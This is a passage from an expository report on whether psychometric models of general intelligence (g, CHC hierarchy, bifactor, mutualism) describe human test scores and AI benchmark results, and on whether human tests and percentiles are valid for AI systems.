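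The result held when the researchers made some of the influences slightly negative or set many of them to zero. They also divided the abilities into four groups, with stronger positive influences within groups (0.08) than between them (0.02). A factor analysis then found four correlated factors with a general factor above them, the same structure as the CHC hierarchy, even though the model had no general factor built in.

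### One set of correlations, two explanations

A smaller case can be worked out by hand. Take three abilities whose capacities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and let each be raised by 0.2 times the other two. Growth stops when dxᵢ/dt is zero, and the equation then reduces to

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃

with matching equations for x₂ and x₃. Solving the three together gives

x₁ = (5/18) × (4K₁ + K₂ + K₃)

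and again the others have the same form. Each ability ends up as a mixture of all three capacities, with its own counting four times as much as either of the others.

The correlation follows from the weights. The variance of x₁ is proportional to 4² + 1² + 1² = 18. The covariance of x₁ and x₂, which measures how much they vary together, is proportional to (4 × 1) + (1 × 4) + (1 × 1) = 9. Dividing 9 by 18 gives a correlation of 0.5, and the other two pairs have the same correlation.

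Suppose instead that one common factor causes all three abilities, with a loading of 0.71 (the square root of one half) on each. Every correlation is then 0.71 × 0.71, which is again 0.5. The two explanations predict the same table of correlations, so no amount of test data of this kind could show which is correct. In their 2019 paper, Kan and colleagues found a set of mutual influences for Spearman's school measures that yields exactly the same correlations as a single factor.

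The explanations predict different effects when somebody intervenes. If all three capacities are 3, each ability settles at 5. Doubling the first capacity to 6 raises the first ability to 8.33 and the other two to 5.83, so the other two gain a quarter as much as the first. In the common-cause model, all three abilities would rise equally if the factor itself rose, but the other two wouldn't change if the improvement was specific to the first ability.

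Even if mutualism is correct, the correlations don't show how much raising one capacity would lift the other abilities. The simulation with sixteen abilities also produced correlations of about 0.5, but by the same algebra, raising one capacity there lifts each other ability by only a sixth as much. Many weak influences can add up to a strong positive manifold, which fits well with the usual finding that training one mental skill does little for others.

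A high loading on *g* is similarly ambiguous. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues made one of sixteen abilities strongly influence all the others, and it had the highest loading. When they reversed the influences, so that the others helped this ability and it did little for them, it still had the highest loading. A developer who improved the benchmark most correlated with everything else might therefore be improving either an ability that drives general progress or one that mainly reflects it.

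### Network studies of the Wechsler tests

Exact ties like these do not always occur. When a battery contains many tests, a network and a hierarchy can predict slightly different correlations, and researchers can check which prediction is closer to the data.

They do this with partial correlations. Two subtests are linked in the network if their scores still correlate after the analyst has allowed for all the other subtests. In their 2020 study, Kan and colleagues worked out the links from the scores of 1,800 Americans on the fifteen Wechsler subtests, removing those that were not statistically significant. They then fixed the pattern of links and tested it on 1,112 Hungarians. They fitted the hierarchy and the bifactor model to the same Hungarian scores:

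| Model | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.037 | 36,849 | 37,190 |
| Bifactor | 0.048 | 36,966 | 37,267 |
| Higher-order *g* | 0.056 | 37,061 | 37,317 |

All three columns measure misfit, so lower is better. An RMSEA of 0.05 or less counts as a good fit. The AIC and BIC add a penalty for each estimated quantity, and the network has 32 more of these than the hierarchy. The network still did best on every measure.

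Testing the network in a second country makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of the American data. But the analysts carried over only the pattern of links and estimated the strength of each link again from the Hungarian scores. The hierarchy was also at a disadvantage because it came from a theory that allowed few exceptions, while the network came from a search through real scores. Letting some subtests in the hierarchy measure two broad abilities might close part of the gap. A link in the network shows only that two subtests are related, not that one ability makes the other grow.

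Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, object to directly comparing the fit of latent variable and network models when one is exploratory and the other confirmatory. An exploratory model should fit the data well because its structure is derived from them, whereas a confirmatory model's structure is fixed in advance. In their own analysis of American Wechsler scores, both kinds of model fitted adequately, and they conclude that the choice should depend on which theory of intelligence the researcher is using.

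This is a fair objection to studies that build a network and test it on the same people. It applies much less to the Hungarian test, because the network's structure was also fixed in advance there, and Schmank and colleagues accept that two confirmatory models can be compared. Their results don't especially favor *g* either, since a model with four correlated broad abilities and no *g* above them fitted significantly better than the hierarchy in two of their three age groups.

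Kan and colleagues (2024) investigated why bifactor models keep fitting better than rival models. The bifactor model may be true, the measures of fit may be biased towards it, or the truth may be a network and the bifactor model just the more flexible of two wrong descriptions. To find out, they simulated data so that they knew the true model for each data set. They generated 1,000 data sets from a hierarchical model, 1,000 from a bifactor model and 1,000 from a network model, with 1,425 people in each, and fitted all three models to all 3,000.

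Bias was not the explanation. When the hierarchy was true, the BIC favored it over the bifactor model every time, and the AIC did so in about 97% of cases. When the network was true, the bifactor model beat the hierarchy every time, just as it usually does in real studies. The bifactor model also won every time when it was the true model. But if it were true of real people, it should fit their data almost perfectly, and in published studies it fits only fairly well. The researchers therefore consider a network the more plausible explanation.

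The argument is sensible but not decisive, because a hierarchy or bifactor model slightly different from the ones tested could also produce a fairly good but imperfect fit. As Kan and colleagues acknowledge, someone can always come up with another model that fits as well, so statistics alone can't establish what generated the scores.

### Following people over time

Mutualism is a theory about growth, so the better test is to measure the same people more than once. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave tests of vocabulary and of reasoning with visual patterns to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They modelled the changes like this:

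change in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier reasoning

They used an equation of the same form for the change in reasoning. β describes how a person's starting level affects later gains in the same ability, and is usually negative because people near their ceiling have less room to improve. γ is the coupling, the extent to which one ability predicts gains in the other. Mutualism predicts a positive coupling in both directions. Raymond Cattell's investment theory, in which people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge, requires a positive coupling only from reasoning to vocabulary. In the *g* theory, both scores reflect *g* on each occasion, and the two abilities have no direct links to each other.

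Both couplings were positive, and the mutualism model fitted far better than the alternative models. Among people who started with the same vocabulary, those one standard deviation higher in reasoning gained about 0.16 standard deviations more in vocabulary. The coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was about 0.20.

The team predicted that the effect would be stronger in younger children, who are developing faster. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) tested this with 227 children measured at about ages six, seven and eight. The couplings were 0.22 and 0.28 from reasoning to vocabulary, and 0.33 and 0.45 from vocabulary to reasoning. The increase was clearer for vocabulary's effect on reasoning, since the difference in the other direction could have been due to chance. To check that their method could detect *g*, the team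 also simulated 1,000 data sets in which *g* drove development, and the method correctly selected the *g* model in 999 of them.

A 2022 study, *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, found couplings of 0.13 to 0.28 between the ages of 7 and 13, in a sample that included children with language disorder. It used a different reasoning test, in which children copy patterns with blocks.

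These studies are the best evidence that abilities help each other, but they did not randomly assign vocabulary size, so a third influence could be involved. For example, children in homes full of books might begin with larger vocabularies and also improve faster at reasoning. In the 2019 study, gains in the two abilities correlated at 0.30 even after accounting for the couplings, so something else probably affected both. The first two studies also measured each ability with a single test. Overall, the evidence suggests that a theory with no direct links between abilities is incomplete, but it does not rule out common causes.

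### Objections from early childhood and from heredity

If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other develop, *g* should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), the psychologist Gilles Gignac looked for this trend in the scores of 5,200 people aged two and a half to ninety. He found that *g* grew only slightly stronger up to about age ten, and much or all of the rise may have come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he noted important limitations.

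The mutualism model can produce an early *g*. When van der Maas and colleagues raised the strength of each influence in their simulation from 0.05 to 0.065, the general factor reached full strength very early, before average ability had begun to rise much, and then stayed stable. The correlations could therefore form before children are old enough to take Gignac's tests. Van der Maas and colleagues also cite a study of babies aged 7 and 12 months whose scores on different tests correlated much less than older children's do. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes mutualism harder to test, because the theory can now fit either a slow rise or an early plateau. They accept that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for the theory.

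Gignac also considers it unlikely that a web of separate influences would happen to produce correlations that one factor accounts for. One factor did fit the scores well in the simulation with sixteen abilities, but that simulation made all the influences equal, which nobody expects of a real mind. Gignac's doubt therefore counts somewhat against the simplest version of the theory, and less against versions with uneven influences, which produce several factors, as real test batteries do.

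Twin studies find that scores on the general factor are substantially heritable. This seems to support *g*, but mutualism can also explain it if many unrelated genes affect the separate capacities. Mutualism has more difficulty explaining why tests with higher loadings on *g* also tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different capacities correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09, which reintroduces a small common cause. By 2017 they were proposing a combined model that kept mutualism at its core but added overlapping processes in the tests and made some abilities, perhaps working memory, more central than others. They also point out that some networks with strong links can switch abruptly from one stable state to another, although the simple growth model above does not.

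### The claim that g weakens at higher ability

Some studies have found that test scores correlate less among people of high ability than among people of low ability. If this is right, an overall score would be least informative for the most able people, whose strengths would be the most varied. This would matter for systems of AI capability tiers that attach the strictest duties to the top tiers.

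The evidence is disputed. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues judged that researchers had not consistently replicated either this effect or the related claimed weakening of *g* with age. One review of more than fifty studies on age found that some supported the claim, some found the opposite and many showed no pattern. Later studies may have changed the balance of evidence.

One reason for the confusion is that selecting a group by ability changes the correlations within it. If scores on two tests are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.04 among people whose total is above average, and it falls just as far among those below average. A weak correlation among top scorers is therefore no evidence that *g* has less influence at high ability, and researchers need to compare it with the correlation in a low-scoring group selected in the same way. An easy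 test can also weaken the correlation among top scorers, because when most of them get nearly full marks, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

Likewise, the scores of the few best AI models may barely correlate when only those models are compared, but this alone would not show that general ability has split into separate skills.

### What the models imply for a ladder

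The human evidence favours some direct influence between abilities but does not exclude common causes as well. An overall score is a useful summary under any of these explanations, but they have different implications for what else improves when an AI system gets better at, for example, mathematics. If the gain came from a process that chemistry also uses, the system also improves at the chemistry tasks that need that process. Under mutualism, chemistry might improve only later, after further training in which the system's mathematical ability helps it learn chemistry. A higher overall score is therefore a good reason to test dangerous abilities sooner, but an unchanged score does not justify skipping the tests, because a single ability can improve on its own.

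| Model | Is one number enough? | Do gains spread? | Does a weak ability hold others back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order *g* (CHC) | For a rough ranking; broad abilities still need their own scores | Yes, if *g* itself rises; otherwise a gain stays within its broad ability | No, but low *g* lowers all of them |
| Bifactor | Only where the general factor accounts for most of the score | No prediction without a theory of causes | No prediction without a theory of causes |
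| Sampling and process overlap | As a summary only | To tasks that use the improved process | A weak shared process lowers performance on every task that needs it |
| Mutualism | As a summary only; very different profiles can give the same number | Partly and over time, to the abilities it helps | Yes, because it gives them less help as they grow |

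## Checking whether AI systems show the same structure

Spearman's method also works on AI models. In the table of scores, each row is a model instead of a person, and each column is a benchmark instead of a test.

Correlations between benchmark scores describe differences between models, so they can't show how abilities are organised inside any one model. Even a hard benchmark won't correlate with any other if every model scores 95% on it. This problem keeps recurring because models often reach the top of a benchmark within months, and researchers then switch to a harder one.

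### One large dimension

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to check this, using 29 language models from 2020 to early 2023, including several versions of GPT-3. Scores on 27 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text), and concluded that language models have more than one underlying capability. But the three-factor model fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.26 where 0.05 or less counts as good. This is unsurprising, since there were barely more language models than tasks. Comprehension and reasoning also correlated with each other at 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them.

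Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used many more models. They took 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They sorted twelve tests into four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, knowledge of particular subjects, and reading and writing. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73.

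However, the CHC hierarchy failed when Ilić and Gignac fitted it, because two of the broad abilities had negative variances, which are impossible. They then fitted a bifactor model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They called it "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. A strong general factor could appear in either case, but a model that has learned the contents of a textbook can answer its questions without being able to solve a new kind of problem. Krakauer cites the study to support theSview that the factor reflects achievement, but Ilić and Gignac say that this remains to be determined.

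More recent models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming, long documents and the use of software tools. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

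Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the entries were missing. The main result therefore comes from the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance in their scores.

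*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, used a more varied set of tests, including video, games and operating a computer. The first component explained only about half the variance. A much smaller second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

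| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for a general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% for a single factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% for the first component |

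The percentages are not strictly comparable, because components, unlike factors, include variance unique to each test. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores by copying from similar models, which may make the data look more consistent than they are. Even so, every study found a positive manifold or something very close to it, and most found it stronger than in people.

The correlations are stronger in AI models partly because the tests have less random error. An AI benchmark can contain thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired or lose interest. The tests that Ilić and Gignac used had a median reliability of 0.97, compared with an average of 0.88 that the Wechsler manual gives for its subtests. But even among their six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

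### No agreed second layer

The studies found different factors below the general factor. Burnell and colleagues found comprehension and reasoning, Ilić and Gignac found a blend of knowledge and reading, and Epoch AI found something that looks like one company's priorities. None of these results matches the set of broad abilities that CHC theory describes in people.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared possible structures directly, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. It fitted six structures, including a single general factor, a hierarchy, a bifactor model and a set of completely unrelated factors. The bifactor model did slightly better overall. It predicted held-out answers with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the hierarchy, and both had an RMSEA of 0.05. As with human data, such a small advantage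 for the more flexible model is weak evidence about what produced the scores.

They also shuffled the questions, so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture of items from all six, and the more flexible structures still fitted well. Benchmark names are therefore a poor guide to which questions correlate once the general factor is removed. Two questions from a "reasoning" test may have less in common with each other than with a question from another test. If a framework reports separate levels for reasoning, knowledge and so on, we can't assume that the abilities of AI systems divide the same way.

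### Models are not a random sample

Most AI samples mix several generations of models, and later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests can correlate simply because some models are newer. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size in a sample of children aged six to sixteen, because older children know more words and have bigger feet. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age.

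Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. If nothing else linked the two benchmarks, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58. To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The average correlation dropped from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but every correlation stayed positive. A model that did better at science than its release date predicted usually did better at programming too.

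This correction can remove too little or too much. Developers often release large and small versions of a model on the same day, so removing the effect of date leaves most differences in scale. But if general ability is what improved over time, the correction removes some of the general ability it is meant to reveal. The 77% is better treated as evidence that the manifold is more than a side effect of progress than as a measurement of how general AI is.

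Many models on public leaderboards are also not independent of each other, because they are lightly retrained copies of a few originals or blends of two existing models. A sample of 4,000 may therefore contain far less information than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac dropped 85% of their models partly for this reason, and got very similar results when they kept more of them.

Shared training data are harder to correct for. The web contains arithmetic, history and code mixed together, so a model that trains on more of it gets more practice at all three. That alone could make the three abilities correlate across models, even if practice at one did nothing for the others. Developers also work to improve scores on all the benchmarks they know their customers look at, which could make those scores rise together.

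The smallest samples support very few conclusions. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance in four benchmarks between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The drop is weak evidence that general ability is breaking up, because the later figure comes from only four models. Once each benchmark's average is removed, four models can differ in at most three directions, so the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance. With random scores it would typically explain around 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are too few to confirm a second dimension.

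A firmer comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of two adjacent periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories starting to specialise, which is plausible. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so the better models may have scored close to the maximum on the easier tests, which weakens correlations without any change in the underlying abilities.

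### Does a general factor hide specialisation?

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between what was left were negative, and that the average of the ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, with gains in one ability coming at the expense of another.

Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number without any specialisation. Suppose that the five benchmarks have equal loadings on the first component. Their scores are first standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because the squares of the five weights must add up to 1, each weight is 1/√5, or about 0.447. A model's score on the component is then

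G = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅)/√5

where z₁ to z₅ are its standardised benchmark scores. The part of each benchmark score that the component predicts is the weight times G, which is

(1/√5) × G = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅)/5

This is the model's average score, so removing the first component means subtracting that average from each of the model's five scores. The five remainders must then add up to zero.

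For example, a model with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 is far above the norm on everything. Subtracting its average of 1.8 leaves remainders of 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The negative remainders make it look weak at two things it is excellent at. Any model that is above its own average somewhere must be below it somewhere else.

The same constraint fixes the average correlation. Let each remainder have variance v, and let c be the average covariance between two of them. The variance of their sum consists of five variances and twenty covariances (each of the ten pairs counts twice). Since the sum is always zero, its variance is zero too:

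5v + 20c = 0, so c = −v/4

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives an average correlation of −1/4. With k tests, it is −1/(k − 1). If the variances of the remainders differ, the average correlation can shift slightly, but the average covariance is still exactly −1/4 times the average variance.

Krakauer's five loadings lie between 0.44 and 0.46, almost exactly the equal-loading case. Models with only a single general ability and random noise would therefore also produce an average of −0.24, so this value is not evidence of hidden specialisation.

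Krakauer also notes that four negative correlations among the remainders of four benchmarks persisted from one period to the next, and treats this as a sign of a genuine trade-off. But with four tests, the arithmetic pushes the average correlation down to −0.33 in every period, so negative values should persist whatever the models are like.

The correlation for an individual pair can still be informative if it is far from −0.25. With 19 models and no grouping among the benchmarks, it would usually fall between about −0.63 and 0.23 by chance. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, and those for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. All three are outside that range, so there probably is some grouping. Krakauer calls the two groups reasoning and execution, but MATH and GPQA Diamond are also the harder tests. Tests of similar difficulty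 can group together because strong models get similar scores near the maximum on the easy ones.

Finding that abilities fall into separate groups also doesn't show that they trade off against each other. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond scores still correlated at 0.47, so models that were unusually good at school arithmetic for their date also tended to be unusually good at graduate science. To show a trade-off, someone would have to train a model for one ability and find that the other declined.

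### Three possible causes

There are at least three reasons why benchmark scores might rise and fall together across models, and they lead to different predictions.

**Scale.** Some models are bigger and train on more data with more computing power, which may improve each ability separately. If this is the whole explanation, the correlations between abilities should disappear among models of the same scale.

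Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of each model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in its network). Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it leaves out how much data a model trained on, so a better measure might lower the correlation further.

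Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion, a proxy for size. In the standard analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns's preferred model includes size and rescales the scores to allow for guessing and ceilings. Its two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But when Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out, the two largest factors explained almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. The rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

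Hardy and colleagues found a closer connection between size and general ability. Larger models scored reliably higher on the general factor and on a factor specific to a knowledge test, but size had almost no relation to what was specific to the other benchmarks, such as following instructions or solving murder mysteries and similar puzzles. This fits the idea that scale improves abilities together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and general ability, which leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters.

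Two benchmarks may correlate because they test much the same thing, even without any general intelligence behind the scores. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the tests of European and American history correlated at 0.97, and three of the mathematics measures drew questions from the same collection.

Shared subject matter can't fully explain the correlations between benchmarks, though. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. If shared subject matter explained most of the correlation, the gap would be much larger. Overlap in the basic skills that benchmarks require is harder to rule out. Nearly all these benchmarks require a model to read a question in English, keep track of its details and answer in the right format, so a model that is bad at any of those will lose marks across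 them. This explanation is close to process overlap theory, in which different tests require some of the same processes.

The way to test this is to add an unfamiliar kind of task. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models matrix puzzles, in which the solver works out the missing picture in a grid. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, but the result suggests that the general factor may partly reflect ability with text. The lower share in Epoch AI's broader set of tests also suggests this.

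**Transfer.** Finally, learning one skill may improve others. A model that learns to check each step of a proof might also make fewer mistakes in a legal argument. In the mutualism model of human development, abilities correlate because improving one helps improve others.

Epoch AI describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers have the resources to improve them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.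 That evidence dates from before Claude Fable 5 and its successors.

### Changing the training

AI developers can run an experiment that psychologists can't, one close to raising the same child twice with different amounts of arithmetic. Developers can copy a partly trained model, give one copy extra training in mathematics and the other the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, and then test both on chemistry, planning and persuasion. The copies have the same size, history and architecture, so a difference in their chemistry scores must come from the difference in training.

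In such an experiment, a gain in chemistry isn't transfer in any interesting sense if the mathematics problems contain chemistry or teach the model to present its answers in the format the chemistry test expects. The experiment needs the control copy because extra training of any kind might raise the score. The result may also depend on how the model is trained. Imitating worked solutions could teach it the habits of one subject, while rewarding it for correct answers could teach it to check its work. So one experiment can't show how far mathematical skill transfers in general.

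The simplest experiments vary a model's size. Ilić and Gignac describe one in which Google trained versions of its PaLM 2 model with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters and gave them 27 tests. Performance rose with size, though not evenly across tests. Because the developers chose the sizes, this is better evidence than any leaderboard correlation that scale itself raises many abilities. It doesn't show that the abilities help one another.

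Comparisons of models that have had different kinds of further training bear more directly on transfer, although the training was not randomly assigned. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). The instruction-trained models were also often newer, which may account for some of the difference in reasoning. Their lower text-prediction scores are harder to explain by age, since newer models should have been better at predicting text.

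Hardy and colleagues used a larger sample and controlled for model size and for who had submitted each model. Models that used a chat format or instruction training scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions. They scored slightly lower on the general factor and lower on the factor specific to the puzzle stories, although the puzzle-story effect was much less stable. Models with extra training in a particular domain had almost the same general ability as models with no further training. If specialist training usually improved other abilities too, we would expect the specialist models to have higher general ability.

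This is only modest evidence against broad transfer, because people who fine-tune models for a public leaderboard often have small budgets and narrow aims. A large laboratory that trains on millions of varied problems might get a very different result. Epoch AI notes that developers are spending heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving at one thing reliably improved everything. But it also says that models might generalise very well once there are enough of these environments.

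### Which model of ability fits best

The evidence for a positive manifold among AI systems is strong. The manifold appears in samples of very different sizes, in old and new models, and after corrections for date or size. One large dimension also summarises text benchmarks well. A bifactor model and a hierarchy with a general factor on top both describe the scores adequately and fit almost equally well.

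The evidence about causes is much weaker. A mixture of scale and overlapping test demands currently seems most likely. Scale has experimental support and correlates with the general factor, and shared variance drops when tests are more varied, which suggests that overlap matters too. Neither explains the whole manifold. Transfer between skills probably contributes something, but comparisons of released models show little sign that the benefits of narrow training spread widely. There is no good evidence for a single capacity inside each model that corresponds to psychological *g*, and even less for the particular broad abilities of CHC theory.

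For a safety team, the source of an improvement matters as much as its size. If the overall score rises because a larger model was trained on more data, the team has good reason to expect gains in untested abilities too. Added training in one subject may raise the score only because a few benchmarks cover that subject, and an increase from this source is much weaker evidence of gains in other abilities.

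Overall scores are also least dependable near the top, where most frameworks apply their strictest duties. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor, after allowing for other influences on the scores. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

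## Checking whether human tests and percentiles fit AI systems

Correlations between benchmarks only compare AI models with one another. A level such as "90th percentile of skilled adults" compares a model with people, which makes sense only if the test measures the same thing in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving human tests to AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

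### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians often describe a test score with a linear model:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

If the average person has an ability of 0, the intercept is that person's expected score. The rest of the equation is the same as in factor analysis, except that the loading is now in points per unit of ability and the remainder is called error.

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Once we know someone's ability, learning their group tells us nothing more about how they will score. Researchers usually check for three grades of invariance, each stricter than the last:

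- configural invariance, in which the same questions reflect the same abilities in both groups;
- metric invariance, in which the loadings are also equal, so that a unit of ability adds the same number of points in both groups;
- scalar invariance, in which the intercepts are equal too.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, explains that interpreting a difference between human and model scores requires scalar invariance, or an equivalent condition for rating-scale answers. The two weaker grades of invariance are not enough.

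An example shows why the intercepts matter. Suppose that skilled adults' scores on a test of legal reasoning follow the equation score = 60 + 10 × ability, where ability has a standard deviation of 1 and we ignore error. A model with an ability of 0.4 should score 64, which beats about 66% of these adults. But suppose the model gains 10 marks for reasons unrelated to legal reasoning, perhaps because it picks up on clues in the wording of the answer options. Its equation is then score = 70 + 10 × ability, so it scores 74 and beats about 92% of the adults. In Levels of AGI, that would move it from Competent to Expert with no change in its ability.

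Unequal loadings cause errors that depend on how able the model is, so no single correction can fix them. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, give figures for software tasks that show a similar effect. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. For recent models, the tasks they complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as the tasks they complete half the time. For people, the ratio is one to twenty-five. Imagine a model and a person who each have an even chance of finishing a ten-hour task. The model has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, but the person reaches 80% only on a task of 24 minutes. On tasks much longer than ten hours, the person does better, because human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. A test made up of ten-hour tasks would rate the two as equals, while shorter tasks would favour the model and longer ones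 the person. (Some of this difference may come from pooling people with different skills, which flattens the human curve.)

To test for invariance, researchers fit the equation to each group's answers, question by question, and compare the results. This can reveal a question that is unusually easy for machines compared with the rest of the test, but not an advantage that raises scores on every question in proportion to that question's loading, because that looks exactly like higher ability. The check also needs a group of machines that differ from one another, and Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on what the group should be. Some use thousands of models, many of them near copies, while others have one model answer the same questions many times.

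### Personality questionnaires

Much of the direct evidence on invariance between people and models comes from personality questionnaires, which don't test ability. One example from Sühr and colleagues is the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in their answers. When GPT-4 completed the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was only 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variance, and the item was almost as closely related to neuroticism.

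The comparison is imperfect because the human figure describes differences between people, whereas differences between 100 runs of one model are mostly random. But *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, also found loadings substantially different from human ones, and Sühr and colleagues report that varying the model's persona didn't produce invariance either.

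Newer results are more mixed. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested four recent models as "digital twins" of real people, using information such as each person's demographics and responses to other tests. In many conditions, the models' answers grouped into the same five traits as human answers, though sometimes only after the researchers removed a few items. This similarity, called configural invariance, isn't enough to justify comparing the models' average scores with people's.

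*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that questionnaires often fail these checks even between groups of people. That is a good reason not to treat a failed check as proof that models lack some human trait, but it doesn't make the scores comparable.

A questionnaire can also have a consistent structure and still measure the wrong thing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used items about things that language models do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. The models' answers formed five reliable factors, but their self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09, on average, with human raters' judgements of their behaviour.

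Ability tests largely avoid that last problem, because a model that solves an equation is doing mathematics rather than describing itself. The personality findings therefore don't show that ability tests fail. Comparing which questions people and models get wrong gives better evidence of whether they do.

### Whether the same questions are hard for both

If a test works the same way for people and models, the questions that are hardest for people should also be hardest for models. The evidence suggests this is only partly true. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, human ratings of difficulty correlated at −0.52 with the accuracy of language models, so models tended to do worse on problems people considered hard. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. With correlations of this size, human difficulty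 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how the problems or tasks rank for models.

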